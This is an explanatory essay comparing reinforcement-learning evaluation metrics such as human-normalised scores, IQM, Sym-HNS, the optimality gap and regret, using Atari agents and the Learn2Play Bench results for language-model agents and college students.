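| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human score | Mean on human-optimal games | Sym-HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.162 | 0.30 |
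| TWM | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 8 | 0.166 | 0.30 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.190 | 0.35 |
| STORM | 1.22 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 9 | 0.238 | 0.43 |
| DIAMOND | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 11 | 0.127 | 0.24 |
| JEDI | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 11 | 0.297 | 0.53 |

TWM has the lowest mean and the highest median. DIAMOND has the highest mean and the highest IQM, but the lowest mean on the human-optimal games. It averages 2.79 on the agent-optimal games and 0.127 on the human-optimal ones. Lim and colleagues describe this as a 21-fold gap and call the pattern *performance asymmetry*. The older agents with a mean of about 1 beat the human reference in only 8 to 11 of the 26 games.

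Four games, Boxing, Krull, Breakout and Crazy Climber, account for 58% of the sum of DIAMOND's human-normalised scores. The 13 human-optimal games contribute 4%. If DIAMOND had played all 13 at random, its mean would have dropped only from 1.46 to 1.40.

Lim and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the games themselves. Seven of the human-optimal games involve shooting, compared with two of the agent-optimal ones, and more of the human-optimal games use all 18 joystick actions. In Bank Heist, the fire button drops dynamite that can kill the player, and DIAMOND repeatedly blew itself up.

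The human reference scores probably explain part of it too, since the tester's narrow margin in Boxing inflates the score of any competent agent there. This makes the agent-optimal half look better than it is, but DIAMOND is still weak in the other half, where its margin is about an eighth of what a person achieved after two hours of practice.

### Sym-HNS and its weak points

Lim and colleagues propose a different average, *Sym-HNS*, which is the harmonic mean of the two halves:

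Sym-HNS = 2 × a × h / (a + h),

where a is the mean score on the agent-optimal games and h the mean on the human-optimal games. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. They give the example of one agent that scores 11 and 0.1 on two tasks and another that scores 10 and 0.2. The first has the higher ordinary mean, 5.55 against 5.1, but the harmonic means are 0.20 and 0.39. On Sym-HNS, DIAMOND drops from first place to last and JEDI comes first.

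When a is much larger than h, Sym-HNS is close to 2 × h. It therefore mostly measures the human-optimal half, so how Lim and colleagues chose that half matters a great deal. They chose it using the results of four agents, so those four are bound to look weak on it. They did not use results from DIAMOND or JEDI, so the gaps for those two agents are better evidence.

Which side of the cut-off a game falls on can also depend on which results are used. Lim and colleagues list the four-agent average for Freeway as 0.75, exactly the cut-off. But their table of results gives both DreamerV3 and STORM a score of zero in Freeway, which makes the average 0.47. Up N Down, listed at 0.78, also falls just below 0.75 when recalculated from that table. The list may rely on an older set of results for one of the agents.

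If both games switched groups, DIAMOND's mean on the human-optimal games would rise from 0.127 to about 0.20, and its gap would shrink to roughly 15-fold. DreamerV3's mean would be about 0.21, so the two would be nearly tied for last. The asymmetry is therefore real, but it is less certain that DIAMOND is the worst agent. By IQM on the original human-optimal half, IRIS is the worst, with 0.072 against DIAMOND's 0.091.

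Sym-HNS also uses an ordinary mean within each half, so a few games can still dominate the score. JEDI's lead on the human-optimal games comes largely from Bank Heist and Demon Attack, which make up 59% of its total score on those games. On the other 11, STORM has a higher mean, about 0.20 against JEDI's 0.14.

The split would also become outdated if agents improved at Bank Heist and Demon Attack. Researchers would then have to either regroup the games, which would make old and new figures incomparable, or keep calling games "human-optimal" after agents had mastered them.

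The same group dropped the halves a few months later. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, take a harmonic mean over all the games and add 0.1 to each score first, because a score of zero would otherwise make the average zero:

Har-HNS = 1 / (average over games of 1 / (HNS + 0.1)).

JEDI scores higher than DIAMOND on this measure (0.377 against 0.319), although DIAMOND has a marginally higher mean (1.459 against 1.450). The comparison somewhat favours JEDI, because JEDI's figures use the better of two training settings for each game. In the invented example, B now scores higher than A (1.09 against 0.77).

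Har-HNS no longer depends on earlier agents, but it is very sensitive to scores near its lower limit. A game at human level adds 0.9 to the sum of reciprocals, while a game at zero adds 10. DreamerV3 scores −0.06 in Chopper Command, slightly worse than random play, and that game alone adds about 25. The offset of 0.1 is arbitrary, and it gives an agent at exactly human level in every game a score of 1.1 instead of 1.

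### What the IQM leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM because a few extreme runs cannot distort it and because it gives narrower confidence intervals than the median from the same number of runs. In the asymmetry paper, Lim and colleagues object that it often drops entire games instead of unlucky runs. An agent's scores vary less between runs of the same game than between games, so the top and bottom quarters that the IQM discards tend to come from the same few games each time.

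In DIAMOND's list of individual runs, the bottom quarter contains all five runs of Private Eye, Seaquest, Bank Heist and Frostbite. DIAMOND could do somewhat better or much worse in those four games without changing its IQM. A researcher who wants a higher IQM therefore has little reason to work on an agent's worst games.

Discarding the best and worst runs within each game would keep every game in the average, but Boxing and Krull would then dominate it, as they do the mean. An average that leaves out games with extreme scores cannot give full weight to the games where an agent fails.

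Agarwal and colleagues want an average that shows whether an improvement would appear again in a new set of runs, and the IQM suits this well. Lim and colleagues want an average that rewards progress in every game, including the hardest. Agarwal and colleagues did offer a measure for hard games, the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, but the IQM is usually the headline figure.

DeepMind (2020) plotted the fifth percentile of the scores when it presented Agent57. At that percentile, the otherwise excellent agents MuZero and R2D2 scored far below the human reference, while Agent57 scored above it.

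Performance profiles avoid the choice of average, although the scale of the plot can hide the same problem. In a plot by Lim and colleagues with scores up to 8 on the horizontal axis, DIAMOND looks like the better agent because it is ahead of JEDI from about 0.5 to 4 and level with it after that. With the axis cut off at 0.4, JEDI is clearly ahead. For a benchmark of 26 games, it is still safest to publish a full table of scores by game alongside any average.

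### Atari results in 2025 and 2026

Recent results range from far below human level to many times above it, depending mainly on how much the agent plays and which games the researchers include. Atari 100k allows 400,000 frames, and the most common larger budget is 200 million.

On Atari 100k, *NASDAQ* (2026) presents an agent of the same name that learns without practising in a simulation. On the larger budget, Clark et al. (2025), in *Beyond the Rainbow*, add six improvements to Rainbow and train the resulting agent, BTR, in under 12 hours on a desktop computer. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, build Wayfarer, which teaches itself reusable skills such as climbing down a ladder, and test it on ten games where progress had been especially slow.

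| Agent | Games | Frames | Human-normalised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 26 | 400,000 | mean 0.93 |
| DIAMOND | 26 | 400,000 | mean 1.46, median 0.37, IQM 0.64 |
| BTR | 60 | 200 million | IQM 7.6 |
| Wayfarer | 10 hard games | 200 million | mean 0.54, median 0.69, IQM 0.65 |

Lim and colleagues left out agents that plan by searching through possible moves, so DIAMOND's mean of 1.46 is not an overall record for Atari 100k. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) also reports 1.46, but as DreamerV3's IQM after 10 million frames, which is a different average after 25 times as much play. DreamerV3's IQM on Atari 100k is only about 0.5.

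Some of the strongest recent work automates the design of the learning method. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL in *disco rl* and also published it in *Nature*. In DiscoRL, a neural network determines how an agent learns from its experience, and the researchers improved that network by training large populations of agents with it. They report that DiscoRL matches or beats the best existing methods on several benchmarks. GREMLIN lists the budget of its Atari evaluation as 200 million, probably frames.

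The Disco57 version was developed on the 57 standard Atari games, so its results on other benchmarks, such as Procgen, are a better test than its Atari score of whether it is a good learning method in general.

Even very high averages leave room for improvement. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists an agent called LBC with a mean of 11,236% of the human margin, but LBC averages 76.67% when human world records count as 100% and very high scores are capped. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 averaged 74% of the record margin after 200 million steps, but 38% when scores above the record were counted as 100%.

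Language models that can interpret images are well behind specialised agents. *AtariBench* (2026) compares the two on 16 games with 30 seconds of play each, and agents trained for a single game come first in 14. It ranks the players in each game and averages the ranks. This needs no human reference scores, but it discards the size of each lead.

Wayfarer's mean score is lower than its median, the reverse of the usual pattern, because very low scores on a few games pull the mean down and no very high score pulls it up. DreamerV3 has a higher mean than Wayfarer, partly because of an exceptional score in Beam Rider. All the agents that Lintunen and Machado compared struggled on the ten games, and none scored above zero in Pitfall!, a jungle adventure with long stretches between rewards.

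## The optimality gap as shortfall below a threshold

In the four-game example, agent A beat agent B on the mean, the median and the IQM, even though A got only a fifth of the human margin in game 1. The *optimality gap* reverses this ranking. It measures how far each run falls short of a threshold, usually human level, and scoring above the threshold does not improve it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended it as a replacement for the mean, which a few very high scores can dominate. If x is the normalised score of one run and γ (gamma) is the threshold, the run's shortfall is max(0, γ − x). That is γ − x for a run below the threshold and zero for any other run. The optimality gap is the average shortfall over all M × N runs:

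gap(γ) = (sum over all runs of max(0, γ − x)) / (M × N).

A smaller gap is better. With γ = 1, A's shortfalls in the four games are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, so its gap is 0.25. B's are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so its gap is 0.05. A's score of 7.5 in game 4 counts the same as a score of 1.

### The gap and the capped score

With a threshold of 1, the gap is a capped average turned upside down. For any score x,

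max(0, 1 − x) = 1 − min(x, 1),

and averaging both sides over all runs gives

gap = 1 − (mean of the scores capped at 1).

A's capped scores are 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, and B's have a mean of 0.95. Subtracting each mean from 1 again gives 0.25 and 0.05.

Many papers report the capped mean instead of the gap. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) argued that the capped human-normalised score describes general ability better than the uncapped one, because it emphasises games where an agent is still below the human reference.

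The gap equals 1 minus the ordinary mean only if no run scores above 1. Otherwise it is larger by the amount by which runs exceed 1, averaged over all runs. B's mean is 1.0, but its gap is 0.05, because the extra 0.2 in game 4 makes up for the two games where B fell 0.1 short in the mean but not in the gap.

On some benchmarks, normalised scores cannot exceed 1. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, the maximum return is 1,000, and Agarwal and colleagues divided every return by that. The gap then gives the same information as the mean. The same was true of their Procgen results when they rescaled returns between the estimated minimum and maximum for each game. Every method they compared beat PPO, the standard algorithm on which most of those methods build, so the gaps became small when they divided the same returns by PPO's scores instead.

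An experiment in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* shows how to read the two numbers together. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained DQN on Breakout for 10 million steps in three settings. The first was the usual simulation. In the second, the agent watched a monitor through a camera, but the game still waited for its next move. In the third and hardest, the game ran on a separate computer without waiting, and the agent pressed keys through an emulated keyboard. Each agent then played 100 test episodes in the setting it was trained in.

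| Setting | Mean HNS | Optimality gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.320 | 0 | 11.320 |
| Camera, game waits | 0.691 | 0.335 | 1.026 |
| Camera and keyboard, real time | 0.490 | 0.510 | 1.000 |

In the real-time setting, the two numbers add up to 1, so no test episode beat the human reference of 30.5 points. With the camera alone, they add up to slightly more than 1, so a few episodes beat it. In simulation, the gap is zero, so all 100 episodes reached human level.

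### An area in the performance profile

If no score is negative, the gap also equals an area on the performance profile, the curve that shows what fraction of runs exceeds each score. The area lies between the curve and the horizontal line at 100%, from a score of 0 to the threshold.

A run that scores 0.8 counts towards the profile at every level below 0.8 but not from 0.8 to 1. The length of that interval, 0.2, is the run's shortfall. A run that scores above 1 counts at every level up to 1. A's profile is at 100% up to 0.2, 75% from 0.2 to 0.8 and 50% from 0.8 to 1, so the area above it up to a score of 1 is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

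This is also why a single lucky run barely affects the gap. Atari 100k with five runs per game has 130 runs in total, so a run with a non-negative score can change the gap by at most 1/130, or about 0.008, whereas a run with a score of 50 adds almost 0.4 to the mean. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly found narrower confidence intervals for the gap than for the mean on this benchmark.

### Human level is the target

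On a human-normalised scale, a gap of zero means that every run did at least as well as the reference player, though not necessarily perfectly. Agarwal and Castro describe the gap as the area up to human performance and, a few lines later, as the distance from "optimal performance". Both descriptions are correct only if the human score used as the upper anchor is the best attainable score.

The optimality gap ignores scores above the threshold, and how much this matters depends on the game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give −3,272 as the optimal score in Skiing, a human-normalised score of about 1.08, so an agent with no shortfall has little left to gain. In Breakout, the simulation-trained agent of Zhou and colleagues had a human-normalised score above 11.

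The gap also depends on the human reference scores. For DQN on the eight games that the second section normalised with both tables, the gap is about 0.18 with the 49-game table and 0.34 with the 57-game table, counting each game's average as one run. Beam Rider and Enduro account for nearly all of the increase. Boxing adds nothing to the gap because DQN is far above human level with both tables. The tester's poor Boxing result therefore no longer inflates the average, but it sets a threshold that almost any trained agent can pass.

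The optimality gap also depends on what counts as one score. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 in half of its episodes and 1.5 in the others. Agarwal and colleagues average a run's episodes into one score, so the run scores 1 and the gap is zero. Zhou and colleagues count each episode separately, so the gap is 0.25. With the second method, the human tester would also have a gap above zero unless they scored the same in every episode. Averaging before capping can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, so two gaps are comparable only if the researchers averaged and capped in the same order.

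### Moving the threshold

The definition allows thresholds other than 1. The next table gives the gaps of agents A and B at five thresholds, and each gap as a percentage of its threshold.

| Threshold γ | A's gap | B's gap | A's gap / γ | B's gap / γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 | 15% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 25% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 44% | 50% |
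| 10 | 7.50 | 9.00 | 75% | 90% |

B has the smaller gap at any threshold below 1.5, and A has the smaller gap above it. At a low threshold, only an agent's worst games contribute to the gap. As the threshold rises, more runs fall below it and their scores count in full. Once the threshold γ is higher than every score, the gap is γ minus the mean, so it ranks agents as the mean does.

Agarwal and colleagues consider 1 a sensible threshold for human-normalised or min-max-normalised scores. For researchers without a particular target, they suggest plotting the gap divided by the threshold, γ, over a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the agent with the lower curve is better, and the ranking changes where the curves cross.

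Toromanoff and colleagues chose a much more demanding cap. As Fan describes it, their measure sets the human world record at 1 and caps scores at 2. An agent therefore gets credit for improving until it has beaten random play by twice as much as the record holder did, far more than the two-hour tester did.

### Scores below random play

An agent that does worse than random play has a negative score, so its shortfall from 1 is greater than 1. The definition of Agarwal and colleagues has no lower limit. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, write the gap as the average of

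max(1 − min(1, max(0, HNS)), 0),

which turns negative scores into zero before measuring the shortfall. (The outer max has no effect, since the inner part is never below zero.) Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues clip their capped score at zero in the same way. The clipped version always lies between 0 and 1, and it is the one that matches the area in the profile from level 0 upwards. To include negative scores, the area would have to extend to the left of zero.

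Zhou and colleagues seem not to have clipped negative scores. When they tested their simulation-trained agent on camera images, it failed almost completely, with a median of 2 points. Many episodes must have ended below the random player's 1.7 points and so had negative normalised scores, but the mean of 0.0316 and the gap of 0.9684 still add up to exactly 1. Clipping the negative scores would have made the gap smaller.

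Clipping negative scores to zero hardly changes the optimality gap on Atari 100k. The lowest score that Lim and colleagues report for existing agents is −0.08, which gives a shortfall of 1.08 without clipping and 1.00 with it. Averaged over 26 games, the difference is 0.003. Clipping can matter more in games where the human tester scored only slightly better than random play. In Double Dunk, the tester's margin was about 2.2 points, so an agent that does two baskets (four points) worse than random play has a score of about −1.8 and a shortfall of 2.8. Clipping that score would lower the average gap over 57 games by about 0.03.

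Clipping negative scores to zero hides failures, because it treats an agent that has learned a harmful habit like one that has learned nothing. Without clipping, a few games with negative scores can dominate the gap, much as Boxing dominates the mean. I expect most readers will want the clipped figure for comparing agents and the raw table for finding harmful habits. Google Research's rliable library includes the gap among its metrics. A researcher can check whether rliable or any other program clips by entering a single score of −0.5, which gives a gap of 1.5 without clipping and 1 with it.

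### Newer agents and the games below human level

Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published Atari results from 200 million frames of training and found that the ranking of agents changed with the metric. They compared eight agents, from two versions of DQN to the newer M-IQN and DreamerV2, on 55 games with sticky actions. The newer agents typically improved on the median and the IQM but, judging by the optimality gap, seemed to do worse than older ones on games where scores were below human level.

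The crossing performance profiles of Rainbow and IQN show how this can happen. IQN leads at high score levels, but only levels up to 1 count towards the gap, so Rainbow has the smaller gap. After so much training, the middle runs of a good agent are already past human level, so the median and the IQM mostly reflect gains that don't affect the gap.

The evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for the order of any two agents. Most agents had five runs per game, M-IQN had three, and DreamerV2's averages were very uncertain even with 11 runs. M-IQN also had a claimed lead over Rainbow on the median, but their intervals overlapped heavily.

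### Agent57 and MuZero

The clearest reversal is in the Agent57 paper. The paper compares Agent57 with MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game; R2D2, which keeps a memory of earlier frames; and NGU ("Never Give Up"), which rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 builds on NGU. It learns 32 strategies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller chooses which one to use. The paper also adds this controller to R2D2.

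The gaps here are 1 minus the published capped means.

| Agent | Capped mean | Gap | Games above human score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 100.00% | 0 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% |
| R2D2 with controller | 96.93% | 0.031 | 54 | 5,462% | 2,358% |
| NGU | 95.07% | 0.049 | 51 | 3,422% | 1,360% |
| R2D2 | 94.33% | 0.057 | 52 | 4,622% | 1,936% |
| MuZero | 89.92% | 0.101 | 51 | 5,662% | 2,382% |

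MuZero has the highest mean and median and the largest optimality gap. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which adds about 482 percentage points to its mean, but did no better than random play in Venture. It was below human level in only six of the 57 games, so its gap of 0.101 means an average shortfall of about 0.96 in those six, where it learned almost nothing. Reaching human level in all six would have raised its mean only from 5,662% to about 5,672%.

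NGU also failed to beat the human in six games, but its average shortfall in those games was about 0.47, so its optimality gap is half as large. Counting the games above human level does not show this difference.

Some of the games that held agents back have rare or delayed rewards. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge can require hundreds of actions before the first reward. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate, but the reward arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which early mistakes caused a bad result. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of training, but took 78 billion to pass it in Skiing, the last game. On a capped average, all the progress over those 73 billion frames came from the last six games.

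Agent57's perfect capped mean slightly overstates its performance. The researchers averaged six runs per game before capping, and used the highest value of that average during training as the final score. Agarwal and colleagues warn that taking this maximum biases scores upwards. An individual run may therefore have stayed below human level in some game, and a gap calculated from final run scores could be above zero. The researchers also took MuZero's figures from its own paper rather than testing it under identical conditions. The difference between MuZero's gap of 0.101 and Agent57's gap of zero is too large for either issue to change the ranking.

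### Progress past the threshold

Lim and colleagues object that the gap does not measure any progress past human level. Fan makes the same complaint about capped scores, because a score of 100% shows that an agent passed the human reference but not by how much.

Agarwal and colleagues accept this as a premise of the metric. They recommend the gap when a score of 1 is the target and improvements beyond it matter little, for example when the aim is human-level play. The gap suits that aim well. MuZero's six failures barely affect its mean but account for its whole gap.

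The optimality gap also reflects agents' failures on Atari 100k better than Lim and colleagues suggest. They argue that the gap, like other arithmetic averages, hides the split between games where agents excel and games where they fail. But the 13 human-optimal games, the hard half of the benchmark, contribute at least 0.44 to DIAMOND's gap and only 4% of its total score. The other 13 games can add little to the gap, because DIAMOND beats the human in at least ten of them. JEDI, which Lim and colleagues built to do better on the hard half, has the smallest gap of the six agents there. They are right that the gap weights equal gains equally, so going from 0.01 to 0.11 in Seaquest counts the same as going from 0.85 to 0.95 in Kangaroo, though the first may be the greater advance.

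The objection becomes much stronger once agents pass the threshold in every game. Like Agent57, they all have a gap of zero, so the metric can no longer rank them. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that their 100% "by no means marks the end of Atari research", since MuZero's averages were still much higher and all agents were far from optimal in some games.

Moving the threshold solves much of this problem while keeping the focus on failures. For example, DreamerV3 averages 38% when scores are capped at the human record. That is a gap of 0.62, which leaves plenty of room to measure further progress.

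## Measuring against the best possible score

Scores capped at the human record cannot measure progress beyond it. The best possible score in a game is the only anchor that no agent can exceed, so it shows how much room for improvement is left. That score is unknown for most games, so researchers use various substitutes and sometimes wrongly call them "optimal".

### Distance from the optimum and regret

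The *distance from the optimum* is the best attainable score minus the player's score. DQN averaged 18.9 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, so its distance was 2.1 points. Dividing by the gap between random play and the optimum puts different games on one scale:

distance = (optimum − score) / (optimum − random).

The normalised distance from the best possible score is 0 for a perfect player and 1 for a random player. If z is the score rescaled so that random play gets 0 and optimal play gets 1, this distance is 1 − z.

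*Regret* applies the same idea to games that involve luck. It is the optimal return minus the agent's expected return:

regret = G* − E[G].

Here E[G] is the agent's average return over very many episodes, and G* is the highest average return that any strategy can achieve. If a game awards 100 points for correctly guessing a coin toss, the best strategy averages 50. An agent that always guesses heads therefore has no regret, even though its average is 50 points below the highest possible score. In a game without luck, regret equals the shortfall from the highest possible score.

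For an agent that learns as it plays, researchers often add up the regret over all its episodes. If the optimum is 100 and the agent scores 20, 60, 100, 100 and 100, its total regret is 120, or 24 per episode, even though it ends up playing perfectly. Total regret includes the points lost while learning, which a final score leaves out.

### Where the upper anchor comes from

An upper anchor can come from several sources, and each has a typical error.

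| Source | What it establishes | Likely error in the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | No score can be higher | Too large if no player can reach the limit |
| Exact solver | The best attainable score | None, if the solver is correct |
| Proved upper bound | No score can be higher | Too large if the bound is loose |
| Search by a program | A score that is attainable | Too small if the search missed something better |
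| Best score yet seen | A score that is attainable | Too small, and it changes with each new record |

The rules of Pong set a maximum score that agents nearly reach. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the limit of 1,000 is looser for some tasks. For example, a simulated dog that has to run cannot collect the full reward until it gets up to speed. Human records and the estimated maximum scores of Procgen belong near the bottom of the table.

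Researchers can tell that an anchor is too low when an agent eventually scores above 1, but they get no such signal when it is too high. An agent that scores 0.8 may still have a fifth of the scale left to gain, or it may already be playing perfectly.

### Pong and Boxing on two scales

Perfect play scores far higher on the human-normalised scale in Boxing than in Pong, for the reasons given in the second section. The next table compares that scale, calculated from the 57-game human scores, with one that ends at each game's maximum score. The last column shows each player's progress from random play to the maximum, as a share of the full distance.

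| Game | Player | Return | HNS | Share of the way to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Human tester | 14.6 | 1.00 | 85% |
| Pong | DQN | 18.9 | 1.12 | 95% |
| Pong | Perfect play | 21 | 1.18 | 100% |
| Boxing | Human tester | 12.1 | 1.00 | 12% |
| Boxing | DQN | 71.8 | 5.98 | 72% |
| Boxing | Perfect play | 100 | 8.33 | 100% |

DQN's human-normalised score is more than five times as high in Boxing as in Pong, but its play is much closer to perfect in Pong. Perfect play would raise its score by 2.35 in Boxing and by only 0.06 in Pong. Going from DQN's current play to perfect play would therefore raise an average of human-normalised scores about 40 times as much in Boxing as in Pong.

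The human scale also hides differences between agents that are near the maximum. When Lu and colleagues reproduced five agents in Pong, DIAMOND averaged 19.7 and Simulus 20.8. Their human-normalised scores, 1.14 and 1.18, look almost the same, but DIAMOND was 1.3 points short of the maximum score of 21 and Simulus only 0.2. Each agent had a single training run, so this is weak evidence that Simulus is the better method, but it shows that Simulus had almost no room left to improve its score in Pong.

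### Twenty games with hidden rules

Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, applies upper anchors to language models. It consists of 20 text games with invented rules that the player has to discover. The player sees a goal and a list of actions, chooses an action, and reads what happens. In a game about winning a promotion, diligence gets the player nowhere, but taking a co-worker's lunch brings the goal closer. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and infers his tastes from what he accepts.

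Ten of the games repeat the same instance in every episode. The other ten change the visible situation, such as the menu or the guests, but keep the same rules. A player gets five episodes in most games and ten episodes in five harder "challenge" games. Agents can use what they learned in earlier episodes but cannot see the games' source code.

A score of 100 matches the game's reference score. Li and colleagues grade the evidence for each reference:

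- Fourteen are *exact*. A proof, or a solver that knows the rules, shows that no higher score is possible.
- Two are *partial*, which means that the researchers proved a value but not that it is the maximum.
- Four are *estimated*, and come from a search through legal play or from a cap on the score.

This unusually careful grading also shows how much of the benchmark lacks a proven optimum. The five challenge games have triple weight, so they make up half of the overall score, and three of them have only estimated references. Games with estimated references carry a third of the total weight, and games with partial references carry another 7%.

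An error in the reference score changes the measured distance from the optimum much more than it changes the ranking. For example, the challenge game Catnip has an estimated reference of 320, which gives the best agent a score of 73.0 and the best human 70.3. If the true maximum were 400, these scores would fall to 58.4 and 56.2. The agent would still be slightly ahead, but both would be much further from perfect play, and their overall scores would each drop by about 1.5.

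### What the models and the students scored

The benchmark has four metrics. *Max* is the highest score in each trial, averaged over the three trials. *Mean* is the average score over all episodes. *Learning Gain* is the average of the last two or three episodes minus the average of the first two or three. *Learning Slope* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per episode.

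A language model needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Li and colleagues tested 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source harness. They also tested two models in their developers' own harnesses, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6-SOL in OpenAI's Codex. College students played the same games for comparison.

| Player | Mean | Max | Learning Slope | Learning Gain |
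|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top human in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 7.33 | 21.6 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 6.59 | 27.1 |
| OpenCode, Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 5.22 | 23.0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 76.2 | 5.88 | 23.8 |
| OpenCode, Opus 5 | 53.8 | 74.5 | 5.13 | 21.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-SOL | 54.8 | 74.3 | 5.66 | 22.2 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6-SOL | 41.1 | 57.0 | 3.71 | 14.5 |
| Mean human | 31.2 | 43.6 | 2.72 | 10.4 |
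| OpenCode, GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 34.0 | 1.83 | 9.2 |

At their best, the top human gets closer to the reference than Claude Code with Opus 5, falling 15.7 points short compared with 18.2. Averaged over all episodes, the agent does better, falling 37.7 points short compared with the human's 46.5. These averages are close to regret per episode because they include the points lost while learning the rules.

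The difference in Max may be luck. Li and colleagues estimate that Claude Code's Max would have a standard deviation of 4.4 with one trial per game. Averaging three trials reduces that to about 2.5, which is also the size of the top human's lead. The agent's lead of 8.8 in Mean is about five times the corresponding standard deviation.

In Max, GPT-5.6-SOL scored 17.3 points higher with Codex than with OpenCode, and Opus 5 scored 7.3 points higher with Claude Code than with OpenCode. Each score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by 5.6 points in OpenCode, but Li and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so 81.8 is probably not the best score that models could reach in October 2026.

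Most agents improved more slowly when the situation changed between episodes, even though the rules stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran the ten changing games a second time with the same instance in every episode. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the instance repeated and by 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 in OpenCode improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points, respectively. In one game, Opus 5 recognised a new boss's type from the boss's desk, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch.

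Comparing scores with the maximum also helps identify agents that stop learning too early. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into more valuable gems, and the maximum score is 791. One agent tried one combination of higher-value gems, which failed, and then wrote itself an instruction never to try any others. Its five scores were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. A score of 83 is about a tenth of the maximum, but without that reference the agent would appear to have mastered the game.

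### The top human is many people

For the top human in the table, Li and colleagues picked the player with the highest single score in each game, so the 84.3 may combine the results of up to 20 different students. Any one student may not have come close to it over all the games.

Picking the best of 21 to 30 people also favours lucky players. In PrimordialSoup, a game about discovering chemical reactions, the top human reached the maximum of 110 in the first episode. That may have been skill, but with so many players, one could have found the right recipe by chance.

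An agent's Max is the average of three trials, so it doesn't benefit from this kind of selection. In GemForge, Gemini 3.5 Flash has a Max of 72.6 with a standard deviation of 45.4 over its trials. Scores in that game can't exceed 100, so its best trial must have reached about 99 to produce that average and spread. That trial nearly matched the best student's 99.9, but the benchmark records 72.6 for the agent.

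A similar composite of the agents, which takes the best one in each game, has a weighted Max of 86.4 over the first five games that Li and colleagues list (PrimordialSoup, GemForge, Catnip, Dungeon and SynergyCorp). The top human has 86.0, and Claude Code with Opus 5 alone has 83.6. Five games are too few to be sure, but much of the top human's lead over a single agent seems to come from taking the best player in each game.

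The selection has the opposite effect on the average score. A student who takes risks may have the highest peak but a poor average, while a more cautious student with a higher average is left out. The figures of 62.3 and 53.5 therefore show that Claude Code has a better average than the students with the best peaks, but not that it has a better average than every student. The students also had a reason to take risks, since they were paid extra for the highest scores.

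That incentive may partly explain why, in the games that repeat, students changed their sequence of actions more from one episode to the next than agents did. After a drop in score, students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and agents did so 52 times out of 238. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that people explore more. The numbers are small, though, and the agents compared were six versions of Opus 5 with simpler methods, not the much stronger Claude Code.

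The mean human score of 43.6 represents a typical player better, and 30 of the 31 combinations of model and method that Li and colleagues tested have a higher Max. But unlike the students, the agents could use code. In Model Auditor, where the player must predict the output of an unknown machine, Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the machine's hidden rules and reached 100 in two episodes.

The weighting works against the agents, however. Li and colleagues chose the five challenge games based on pilot runs with several agents, so half of the overall score comes from games that agents had already found hard. Pilot runs with students might have led them to choose different games.

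### An optimum that knows the rules

The solvers that compute exact best possible scores start with the rules, which players have to discover. Whether it is fair to measure players against those scores depends on what the measurement is for.

To see the problem, suppose 100 points lie behind one of ten doors, the player opens one door per episode, and the prize never moves. A solver that knows the right door scores 100, which is the optimum. A newcomer's best strategy is to try a new door each episode until the prize turns up, then keep opening that door. Over five episodes, the newcomer finds the prize half the time, so the expected Max is 50. The expected Mean is only 30, because the chance of having found the prize rises from 10% in the first episode to 50% in the fifth. Even with the best strategy, the newcomer's expected regret averages 70 points per episode.

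This has little effect on how players rank, since all of them start without the rules, but it matters a great deal when judging how far one player is from the optimum, because part of that distance is unavoidable. It also affects Mean more than Max, since Mean includes every episode in which the player is still searching. Claude Code's average shortfall of 37.7 must include some points that no player could have earned.

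A fairer reference would be the best expected score of a player who starts without knowing the rules. To compute it, researchers would have to say which rules are possible and how likely each one is. That is easy with ten doors but much harder in a game where stealing lunches leads to promotion, because nobody can list all the strange rules the designers might have chosen.

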